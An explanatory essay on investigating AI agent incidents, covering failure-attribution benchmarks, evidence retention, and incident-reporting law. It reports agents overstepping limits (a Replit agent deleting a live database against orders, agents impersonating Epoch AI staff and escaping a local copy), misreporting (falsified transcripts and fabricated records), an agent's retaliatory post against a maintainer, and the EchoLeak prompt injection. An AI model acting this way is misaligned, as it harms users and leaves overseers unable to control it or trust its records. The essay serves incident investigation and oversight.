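Different mechanisms can produce very similar price paths. In simulations by Johnson and colleagues, traders crash the price by crowding into the same strategy. In *Mini-Flash Crashes, Model Risk, and Optimal Execution* (2017), traders act on their own beliefs about the market, and some partly synchronise their trading during a crash. *Herding and Liquidity in Order-Book Markets. III* (2026) studies crises that arise inside the market when traders use borrowed money and prices are only weakly tied to a share's underlying value. It also cites a 2024 simulation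 of flash crash scenarios by Gao and colleagues.

Matching general statistics is an even weaker test than matching one day's prices. Modellers often check whether a simulated market's returns have heavy tails, meaning large price moves occur more often than a bell curve predicts. In the 2018 simulation, returns have heavy tails whether or not a crash happens, so this check cannot distinguish a crash mechanism from ordinary trading.

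A more demanding test checks the model against records that weren't used to build it. Kirilenko and colleagues had second-by-second data on the holdings of each class of trader. If a simulation reproduces the price but not those holdings, its mechanism is probably wrong. Two models that produce the same crash may also imply different ways it could have been prevented, and later changes to market rules can then show which model predicts better.

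### AI systems that look for the culprit

Transcripts of AI agents are often too long for people to read, so researchers have tried to automate the work of attributing failures. In 2025 Zhang and colleagues introduced Who&When, a benchmark of 184 failed runs by groups of AI agents. For each run, people marked the responsible agent and the decisive error, the earliest mistake whose correction would have turned the failure into a success. According to Du and Chen, the best methods initially named the right agent in 53.5% of runs and the right step in only 14.2%.

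Cemri and colleagues classified how groups of agents fail. Their dataset, as summarised in *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026), contains more than 1,600 runs from seven software frameworks. They distinguish 14 kinds of failure in three categories: flaws in the system's design, misalignment between agents, and poor checking of results. These categories can mislead about causes. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) applied the classification to its own agents and put 32.3% of failures under misalignment between agents. Of that figure, 13.2 percentage points were for agents whose actions contradicted their own reasoning, which can also happen to an agent working alone. The category's share is therefore not a reliable measure of how many failures were caused by interaction between agents.

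Automated attribution improved a great deal in 2026. *DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to map which steps relied on earlier ones, then traces how each suspicious step affected the result. In one example, an agent retrieves a correct ranking of films, another overlooks *Demon Slayer* while comparing that ranking with a second list, and the group answers five instead of six. The method identifies the comparison as the source of the error, not the final answer that repeated it.

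Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested newer models with plain prompts in *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*. The models' scores on long transcripts are rough, because the percentages are consistent with a test set of only 28 runs. The study also found that small models have more relevant information than their answers show. One identified the right step in at most 14% of short transcripts, but a simple classifier reading the model's internal activity identified it in 48%.

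Records and test design also affect the scores. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, give the investigating model everything that each agent received as well as what it wrote. *Who&When Pro* contains 12,326 failures that researchers made by replaying a successful run exactly up to some point and then inserting an error. Guo, Long and Zhang (2026), in *BLADE*, used both natural and inserted errors:

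| Researchers | Failures | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deng and colleagues | Natural, Who&When | 72.3% | 52.7% |
| Zheng and colleagues, best model for each measure | Natural, long transcripts | 82.1% | 39.3% |
| Chen and colleagues, without replay | Natural, full records | 65.9% | 30.3% |
| Guo and colleagues | Natural, long transcripts | 58.6% | 31.0% |
| Guo and colleagues | Inserted, one system | 84.0% | 80.9% |
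| Deng and colleagues | Inserted, text only | 85.4% | 80.3% |

The scores above 80% for finding the right step all come from inserted errors. Guo and colleagues' two rows both concern the agent system Magentic-One, but their method found the right step in 80.9% of runs with inserted errors and 31.0% of runs with natural ones. Run length explains part of the gap. Accuracy on inserted errors fell to 56.1% in runs with more than seven agent steps, and the natural runs average 29 steps. Inserted errors can also leave traces that show where they are. In 636 of the 811 Magentic-One runs, the inserted step was the only one that did not match an internal log, so a program could have used the log to find the answer without diagnosing anything. Guo and colleagues therefore removed the log before testing.

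Real incidents are closer to the natural failures, so an investigator should expect an automated tool to find the decisive step about half the time at best. The tool can still suggest where a person should look first. Better records also help. When Chen and colleagues hid the agents' inputs and the description of the system, step accuracy fell from 30% to 17%. Letting the tool replay parts of the run raised it to 33%.

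### Faults outside the agents

A benchmark that requires naming one agent as responsible has no correct answer if the infrastructure was at fault. *CausalLoss-Fin* (Sharma, 2026) gives the example of an agent that handles a disputed payment. The payment system shows the payment as pending, so the agent waits, checks again and closes the case. The payment had gone through four minutes earlier, but the message reporting it got lost, and the customer paid without receiving the goods. A method that can attribute failures only to agents' steps will attribute this one to the agent closing the case.

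Sharma planted known causes in 545 simulated episodes and compared methods that could replay each episode with an action changed or a message repaired:

| Planted cause | Episodes | Changes only the agent's actions | Also repairs one message at a time | Looks for the smallest set of repairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One faulty message | 169 | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Two faults, harmful only together | 126 | 0% | 100% | 100% |
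| Two faults, each enough alone | 70 | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| The agent's own decision | 180 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

As Sharma points out, the first method's design guarantees the zeros in its column. The third row is more informative. Repairing one message at a time fails there for the same reason the but-for test fails, and searching for a set of repairs solves the problem much as Halpern and Pearl's definition does.

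The perfect scores would be hard to match in a real investigation. Sharma's agents were fixed programs, not language models, so every replay was exact, and no loss needed more than two repairs. Sharma also measures the effect of the infrastructure before that of the agent's decisions. If a loss required both a lost message and a poor decision, this order attributes it to the infrastructure, just as fixing the rule first attributed 37 of the 38 points above to the rule.

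Other researchers have begun to test whether a failure comes from the environment or the agent. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) advises investigators to rule out the test and the environment before blaming an agent, by running the same task in a different environment to see whether it still fails. *When Agentic Executions Fail* (2026) describes a benchmark that inserts ten kinds of fault, such as slow tools and misrouted requests, while keeping the model and the task the same. Each task is also run without a fault for comparison.

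In *Verifying the Verifiers*, Hu, Shukla and Huang built a system that decides whether a coding agent failed through its own fault or because the task was defective, such as one with a broken environment or an unreliable test. The best version, which could run code to check its ideas, scored 0.833 for agreement with people, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. People scored 0.929 for agreement with each other. Weaker models attributed failures to the task too often and wrote plausible defences of the agent, much as the AI analysts in the Hugging Face investigation sometimes defended the agents.

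Diagnosing infrastructure faults is difficult on its own. In a test of IT faults by the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, the best model, Claude Opus 4.7, scored 47%, though Anthropic has since released stronger models. An investigator of a real incident has to consider both infrastructure faults and interactions between agents, without knowing in advance which kind of diagnosis the incident requires.

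### Failures with no single culprit

Most of these benchmarks also assume that every failure has one decisive error. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports a study in which three experts were asked to mark every step that contributed to failure in 289 runs. All three agreed on only 16.2% of the steps that anyone had marked, and 56.1% were marked by just one expert. The paper argues that earlier tests made language models look worse than they are by treating reasonable answers as wrong.

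Part of the disagreement probably comes from the question the experts were asked. Chen and colleagues gave their experts full records and a rule for choosing a single decisive step, and these experts agreed much more closely, at 0.64 on a scale similar to Hu and colleagues'. But agreement under a shared rule does not prove that the incident had one culprit. Under this rule, for example, blame for a false claim falls on the agent that should have checked it, even though the failure would not have happened without the agent that made the claim.

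Some incidents may have no decisive error to find. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses the term "diffuse causation" for cases where many individually reasonable actions combine to cause harm, and concludes that only the participating agents as a group can be the cause. The two booksellers are a small example.

*HANSARD* proposes a way to detect such cases. For any set of agents S, it estimates how much the risk of harm falls when they are all absent:

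v(S) = P(harm) − P(harm without S)

In the server example, v is 0 for A and 0 for B, but 1 for the two together. A large gap between the results of removing agents one at a time and removing all of them shows that looking for a single culprit will fail. It does not show that the agents reacted to one another, since A and B crashed the server without exchanging a message. To test for a reaction, an investigator has to keep all the agents running and cut only the contact between them.

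## What an AI incident investigation should have to show

An investigator can replay an incident without the contact between agents only if somebody kept the agents' messages and the models that read them. In several of the incidents described so far, nobody outside the company involved had either. Researchers and lawyers have proposed rules on what companies should keep and who should be able to examine it, and a few laws now require companies to report serious incidents.

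### Records that could show the cause

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) sorts the possible causes of an agent incident into three classes. System factors, such as the agent's training data, its standing instructions and the code around the model, stay the same wherever people use the agent. Contextual factors are specific to a particular situation. Examples are an unclear task, a tool with too many privileges or a web page with hostile instructions hidden in it. Cognitive errors are failures by the agent to notice something, understand it, choose well or carry out its choice correctly.

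Causes from different classes can contribute to the same incident, so finding one does not rule out the others. In the Kiro outage, the engineer's broad role was a contextual factor and Kiro's reported decision to delete the environment was a cognitive error. If Kiro's training had made it favour drastic repairs, that would be a system factor.

To find out which factors applied, an investigator needs three groups of records. Ezell and colleagues separate what should go into every incident report from what a company should keep in case investigators ask for it:

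| Record | In the incident report | Kept for investigators |
|---|---|---|
| Activity logs | A redacted version, or the parts that are not sensitive | Every input and output of the model and the code around it, with times and identifiers |
| System documentation | The exact model and version, and settings that are not sensitive | Training methods, and a list of changes for each new version |
| Tool records | What each tool does and what access it requires | Each action the agent tried, the result, how it got access, and the tool's state before and after |

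The paper's example is EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that researchers reported in 2025. An email with hidden instructions could make the assistant reveal confidential data. Outsiders cannot tell from the public advisories whether the model mistook the hidden commands for its user's or recognised them as malicious and obeyed anyway. The first problem might call for clearer marking of untrusted text, and the second for different training. The model's written reasoning could help show which problem occurred, although Ezell and colleagues warn that such reasoning does not always reflect how a model reached its answer.

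The framework is less suited to interactions between agents. It would presumably treat a message from another agent as contextual information, like the text of a web page. But another agent may change its behavior in response to what the first agent does, which a web page usually doesn't. To show a feedback loop, an investigator would need logs from every agent involved and from the system they shared, with synchronized clocks. AI Investigations, an open website for people who investigate such incidents, adds that the framework does not cover agents pursuing their own goals or how to weigh competing explanations.

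Companies may also delete the records too soon. In 2025 Anthropic kept customers' inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, or up to two years if it detected a violation of its rules, and it stored nothing under its agreements with some customers. OpenAI connected its agents with the Hugging Face intrusion about seven weeks after the agents' message board was first seen. Anthropic found its January incident more than six months after it happened. Both incidents happened in internal tests, where customer retention periods may not apply, but they show how long it can take to learn that a record matters. Ezell and colleagues recommend a default retention period that a company extends when an incident needs more investigation. They also suggest keeping logs longer for agents that do riskier work, such as helping people with financial decisions.

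### METR's questions about the model

On 28 July 2026, METR published *How independent researchers could investigate AI propensities after misalignment incidents*. METR had documented 44 incidents in May in which agents from major developers deliberately acted against their users' intentions. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR wants companies to log all such incidents and investigate the worst in depth, with independent researchers leading or at least reviewing those investigations.

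Some of METR's questions are about the scope of the misbehaviour. An investigation should establish which models took part, which safeguards were active, whether agents deceived people or colluded, and whether they would have done something worse in other circumstances. The rest concern the root cause, such as whether particular training runs rewarded the behaviour and whether the company's planned fixes would remove its cause. To answer them, investigators would need several kinds of access:

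| Access | What it can help to establish |
|---|---|
| Running the models involved | How often the behaviour returns in similar situations |
| Complete transcripts, or the environments the agents worked in | What the agents did and how their reasoning developed |
| Interviews with staff | What people knew and which safeguards they had switched on |
| Searches of the training data, using a language model as a classifier | How often similar incidents happened in training |
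| Retraining without parts of the data | Whether those parts produced the behaviour |

Researchers can apply the but-for test to a model's training by retraining the model. OpenAI found that training had sometimes rewarded its research model for improvised communication. Researchers could train a second copy without the runs in which agents used the first message board, then put both copies through the same test. If the second copy set up message boards far less often, those runs were probably a cause. Training is partly random, so a single pair of models would be weak evidence. Because retraining a large model is expensive, researchers might have to repeat only the last stage of training or use a smaller model, which may not behave the same way.

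Neither proposal is enough by itself. METR's questions focus on the model's tendencies, so investigators who followed only its list might explain the model thoroughly but give too little attention to a wrong network setting. Such a setting would show up in the tool records that Ezell and colleagues propose, but they would not reveal why one model exploited it and another did not.

### Objections of cost, secrecy and security

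The text of transcripts takes little space to store. If the 1,300 transcripts from the Hugging Face incident averaged two million tokens, at roughly four bytes a token, they would occupy about 10 gigabytes, which fits on a memory stick. Copies of the computers the agents worked on would need far more space. Analysis takes more resources than storage, and METR accepts that a full investigation could take weeks or months. It proposes reserving full investigations for the most serious incidents and using narrower ones to establish the basic facts sooner.

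Secrecy is a harder problem because transcripts can contain customers' private data and details of how a company builds its models, and they can also help someone sue. The AI Incident Database, which collects public reports of harm from AI, links companies' reluctance to share incidents to tort liability, since a claimant has to establish harm before claiming damages.

Ezell and colleagues would publish redacted records and show complete ones only to investigators, so few people could check the investigators' conclusions. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that this is a serious loss in such a young field. There are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control, so the public cannot simply rely on an auditor's verdict. Companies can release some evidence without the transcripts behind it. For example, Anthropic published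 how often its models repeated a harmful action in replays.

The security objection is that every outsider with access to a dangerous model is another target for thieves. In August 2026, for example, METR disclosed that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models and had later probed its public-facing systems, though it believed they had reached nothing sensitive. If investigators work on the company's premises, the model does not have to leave. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives another reason for working inside companies. Testing a finished model could not have caught the behaviour behind the Hugging Face incident, because it arose much earlier in development. *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access* (Abdullahi, 2026) reports that Anthropic gave METR researchers that level of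 access to internal systems in October.

Critics think this makes investigators dependent on the company. flyingpenguin's *METR DFIR Role* criticizes METR's work at OpenAI, where the company limited the questions and could remove non-public information: "Embedding is the conflict, stated as the method." But an investigator can work inside a company without giving it control over the findings, and control over publication is the greater danger. Jurkovic and colleagues report that Anthropic had the right to veto their October review of its risk report or to redact any part of it. Anthropic made no redactions, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. An unused veto can still influence reviewers if they soften a draft to make sure it is published.

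### What air accident investigators can do

American air accident investigation had to become public and independent too. Issues in Science and Technology's *A Crash Course for Robotaxis* recounts how the Commerce Department first released all its accident reports after the football coach Knute Rockne died in a 1931 crash. A crash that killed a senator in 1935 led to an independent Air Safety Board. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) began work in 1967 and has since investigated more than 153,000 aviation accidents.

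| | Air accidents in the United States | AI incidents so far |
|---|---|---|
| Authority | The NTSB can demand evidence, and operators must preserve wreckage and records | Outsiders see what the company agrees to show them |
| Recorder | A crash-resistant recorder stores flight data and cockpit sound | The company keeps logs, which an agent may be able to alter |
| Companies involved | Airlines and manufacturers can supply experts and facts, but the NTSB writes the finding | The company usually writes the main account |
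| Finding | The NTSB states a probable cause and any contributing factors | There is no agreed form |

Mackenzie Arnold and Stephan Llerena of the Institute for Law & AI want a similar federal body for AI. Common Dreams' *'Urgency Is Real'* quotes them as saying that, as far as they know, only people with OpenAI's consent have examined the Hugging Face incident. Their proposed body could compel documents and testimony and bring in outside experts such as METR. To protect developers, it would open an investigation only after a clearly defined trigger, limit it to the incident, and keep certain information confidential.

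Legal authority is the easiest part of the aviation model to apply to AI incidents. Investigators of the Iberian blackout lost time negotiating for data, and a power to demand it would have helped. The rule on what companies may do in an investigation would also suit AI incidents. Juniper and L3Harris know the routers in the November air traffic outage better than any outsider, but each blames something the other controls. Under the NTSB's rules, both could supply engineers and propose conclusions, but neither would write the finding. American law also keeps the NTSB's conclusions out of lawsuits for damages, which partly answers the worry about liability.

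"Probable cause" is a useful model for stating a finding. After TWA Flight 800 exploded in 1996, the NTSB concluded that fuel vapour had ignited in the centre wing tank. It could not determine the ignition source with certainty, but named a short circuit outside the tank as the most likely. Readers could see which step was established and which was a judgement. If Anthropic had written its first report this way, it might have listed the internet connection as established and the models' beliefs as uncertain.

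The flight recorder is harder to adapt to AI agents because agents, unlike aircraft, can falsify their own records, as OpenAI's agents did with some of their transcripts. AI Investigations describes another case from July 2025, in which a coding agent from the company Replit deleted a live database despite an order to change nothing. It then wrongly claimed that the deletion was irreversible, and fabricated records. Rein (2026), in *AI systems could cover up misbehavior*, therefore argues that developers should treat transcripts as untrusted input and protect the recording systems as critical to security. An agent should not be able to write to the official copy of its own record.

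Stopping an agent can destroy evidence held in its memory. AI Investigations advises responders to revoke the agent's credentials first, then disconnect it, then suspend it, and to shut it down only as a last step. This order limits the harm early while saving as much of the agent's state as possible. The site notes that there is no standard for preserving that state. AI investigators do have one advantage over air crash investigators, which is that they can replay an agent's decision hundreds of times if its developer keeps the model.

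### An attack without a known operator

Aviation authorities can usually find out who was operating an aircraft, but an AI agent may have no known operator. Scott Shambaugh, who helps maintain Matplotlib, a free library for drawing charts, rejected a code change proposed by an agent running on OpenClaw, the software behind most of Moltbook's agents. The agent researched him and, on 11 February 2026, published a personal attack on him under its own persona.

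The post by itself fits several explanations. The operator might have told the agent to write it, an instruction in the agent's files might have made the agent combative, or the agent might have chosen to retaliate with little encouragement from either. As with the Moltbook posts, an investigator would need the operator's messages, the agent's files and its transcript to tell these explanations apart, and Shambaugh had none of them.

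Someone claiming to be the operator later came forward anonymously. They described the agent as a social experiment in contributing to scientific software, and denied ordering the attack or reading it before publication. They also shared a personality file with instructions for the agent to stand its ground and push back. They said they had switched between models from several providers, so no single company could see everything the agent was doing.

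If this account is true, nobody ordered the attack, but someone wrote instructions that made it more likely. The attack would then be partly the agent's choice and partly the result of its set-up. However, the operator had an obvious reason to deny ordering the attack and could have edited the file before sharing it. AI Investigations still listed the case as "attribution blocked" in June, because nobody had reliably identified who deployed the agent and its autonomy remained in dispute.

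An investigator with legal powers might have done better, but only by acting quickly. They would first have had to trace the agent's accounts to a person or a payment, then ask each model provider for its logs. A provider that kept logs for 30 days would have deleted those from 11 February by mid-March.

Transluce's *Incident Investigations* includes another such case, a volunteer's report from October 2026 on what may have been an agent searching historical newspapers in five archives. The model and the operator are unknown, and a rule requiring developers to preserve evidence is of little use when nobody knows which developer to ask.

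### What the law requires in December 2026

The European Union and two American states have laws on reporting AI incidents, though not all of the duties have taken effect:

| Law | What companies must report | Deadline | Preserving evidence | Outside inquiry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Serious incidents with high-risk AI systems | 15 days, or 10 after a death and 2 for critical infrastructure or widespread infringements | The provider may not alter the system in a way that could affect later analysis before it informs the authorities | Not automatic; the provider must investigate |
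| EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose models | Serious incidents with models that pose systemic risk | Without undue delay | The provider must document the incident | Not automatic |
| California's SB 53 | Critical safety incidents with frontier models | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | No specific rule for incident records | Not automatic |
| New York's RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | Safety incidents with frontier models | 72 hours | No specific rule for incident records | Not automatic |

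Article 73 comes closest to protecting evidence, but it has little practical effect so far. It covers serious incidents, which include deaths, serious damage to health, property or the environment, disruption of critical infrastructure and violations of fundamental rights. It applies only to high-risk systems, such as some of those used in hiring or policing. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus, came into force on 27 July 2026. Lewis Silkin (2026) explains that it moved the start of the main high-risk rules from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety laws. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* specifies that the delay covers Chapter III, sections 1 to 3. Article 73 is in another chapter, so its own start date did not move, but it has hardly anything to cover until the delayed sections apply, because they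 determine which systems are high-risk.

In September 2025, the European Commission published draft guidelines and a reporting template for Article 73 of the AI Act (*AI Act*, 2025). Latham & Watkins expected the final guidelines to apply from August 2026. AI Investigations criticises the article and the draft guidelines for requiring an investigation without setting out how to conduct one. A provider must report once it has established a causal link between its system and the harm, or a reasonable likelihood of one, so a provider that too quickly blames an ordinary fault elsewhere may conclude that it has nothing to report.

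The rules for general-purpose models matter more to companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic. ComplexDiscovery notes that the Omnibus did not delay the European AI Office's full enforcement role, which began in August 2026. The EU's voluntary code of practice calls for signatories to report the chain of events and analyse the root cause. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) says the Omnibus made the AI Office the only supervisor of AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model. The Office will receive some serious incident reports directly.

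California's law has been in force since January 2026, but its definition of a critical safety incident is narrow. Most of its categories require an injury, a death or harm from a catastrophic risk. Another covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if this happens outside a test designed to elicit it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. The law defines a catastrophic risk as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. OpenAI's agents did falsify records, but whether that showed a materially higher catastrophic risk is debatable. Since amendments in March 2026, New York's law has largely followed California's, with a shorter reporting deadline.

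*Autonomous hacks show gap in US frontier AI risk response* (Whitford, 2026) identifies the resulting gap as serious incidents in testing and training that pose no imminent catastrophic risk. Most of that summer's agent incidents fit this description. According to IAPP, Senator Josh Hawley sent OpenAI 16 questions about the Hugging Face attack, and METR's president, Chris Painter, gave evidence to Hawley's subcommittee on 30 September. A hearing can put facts on the record, but senators are not equipped to replay a model's decisions. Some states may act sooner than Congress. StateScoop's *Should states treat AI incidents like aviation accidents, and investigate?* reports that the Aspen Policy Academy has written an investigation framework for Utah.

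Voluntary reports can be very informative. *Incident reports as the practical AI regulator* (Neely, 2026) describes how the testing firm Trajectory Labs gave agents an impossible task in October and told them never to give up. The agents looked for answers on the live website of Epoch AI, a research group, and impersonated its staff. When Trajectory redirected them to a local copy of the site, they twice found a way back to the real one. Both organisations published accounts, so readers can compare the two sides. Neely thinks each was more open because it knew the other would publish. That pressure works only if the victim knows who caused the harm, and in the Matplotlib case the victim did not. Arnold, quoted by LawAI, considers voluntary reports insufficient and wants mandatory reporting backed by the power to investigate.

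### Whether to assume a routine fault

None of these laws settles which explanation investigators should favour when the evidence is incomplete. There are good reasons to start with a routine fault. Wrong settings and software bugs are common, and engineers can often test for them in hours by correcting the setting and running the system again. Researchers who have looked closely at worrying behaviour by AI models have also largely found benign explanations, according to *If we had a misalignment warning shot*. A model may, for instance, have misunderstood its instructions.

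In Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*, an expert named Mitchell makes a similar argument about recent hacking incidents. Mitchell says, "You ask an AI system to hack, and it hacks," and warns that talk of rogue AI can obscure the human decisions that made an incident possible. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, replies that agents from several developers repeatedly chose routes their operators had not authorised. A bad setting at one company cannot explain a pattern across several. But the companies may have made similar mistakes, such as giving agents impossible tasks, so the pattern does not prove that the models were at fault.

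The main argument against the default is that it ends inquiries early. OpenAI's staff had a plausible explanation for some of the warnings they saw before the Hugging Face attack, which gave them a reason to stop looking. An investigator who finds a wrong setting learns very little about whether the agent's behaviour was also a cause, because an agent usually needs some opening to do harm.

Suppose there are 100 incidents. In 90, a wrong setting fully explains the harm, and in the other 10, the harm also required recklessness by the agent. Investigators find a wrong setting in all of the 90 and in nine of the 10. Nine of the 99 incidents where they find one involved recklessness, so finding a wrong setting lowers the probability of recklessness only from 10% to about 9%.

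A test of the agent is much more informative. Suppose investigators put a more cautious model in the same position, and it avoids the harm in 80% of the reckless cases but only 10% of the others. Among the 99 incidents, it would avoid the harm in about seven reckless cases and nine others. If the cautious model avoids the harm, the chance that recklessness was a cause therefore rises from 9% to about 44%. These figures are invented, but the difference between the two kinds of evidence does not depend on their exact values.

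Investigators can therefore reasonably test for a routine fault first, but finding one is not enough reason to close the inquiry. After its agents took unsanctioned actions in July, the UK's AI Security Institute worked to improve the security of its tests and also investigated how failures of the model's alignment had contributed (AISI, 2026, *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*). *If we had a misalignment warning shot* supports the same approach, since researchers reached its benign findings by investigating further. The post concludes that a bad action calls for follow-up before anyone decides what it means.

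Small incidents do not justify the full treatment, and a company that studied every failed agent run in depth would have time for little else. For serious ones, each explanation should have to meet a comparable standard of proof:

| Proposed finding | What the investigation should have to show |
|---|---|
| A wrong setting was enough | The setting differed from what its owners intended, correcting it prevents the harm, and most other agents would have done the same harm with it |
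| The agent's choice was a cause | The agent had a safer option, and a different model in the same position usually takes it |
| Interaction between agents was a cause | Agents received one another's output, and the harm becomes much rarer when only that contact is cut |
| A person directed the agent | A record from before the act contains the instruction, and the agent rarely acts that way without it |
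| The cause is undetermined | Which records are missing, who held them and which explanations remain possible |

More than one of the first four findings can be true of the same incident. The last finding should be an acceptable result, because an investigator who has to name a cause will tend to choose the one with the best records. In a company's own systems, that is often a misconfigured setting, which engineers can look up, rather than the agent's reasons for exploiting it.
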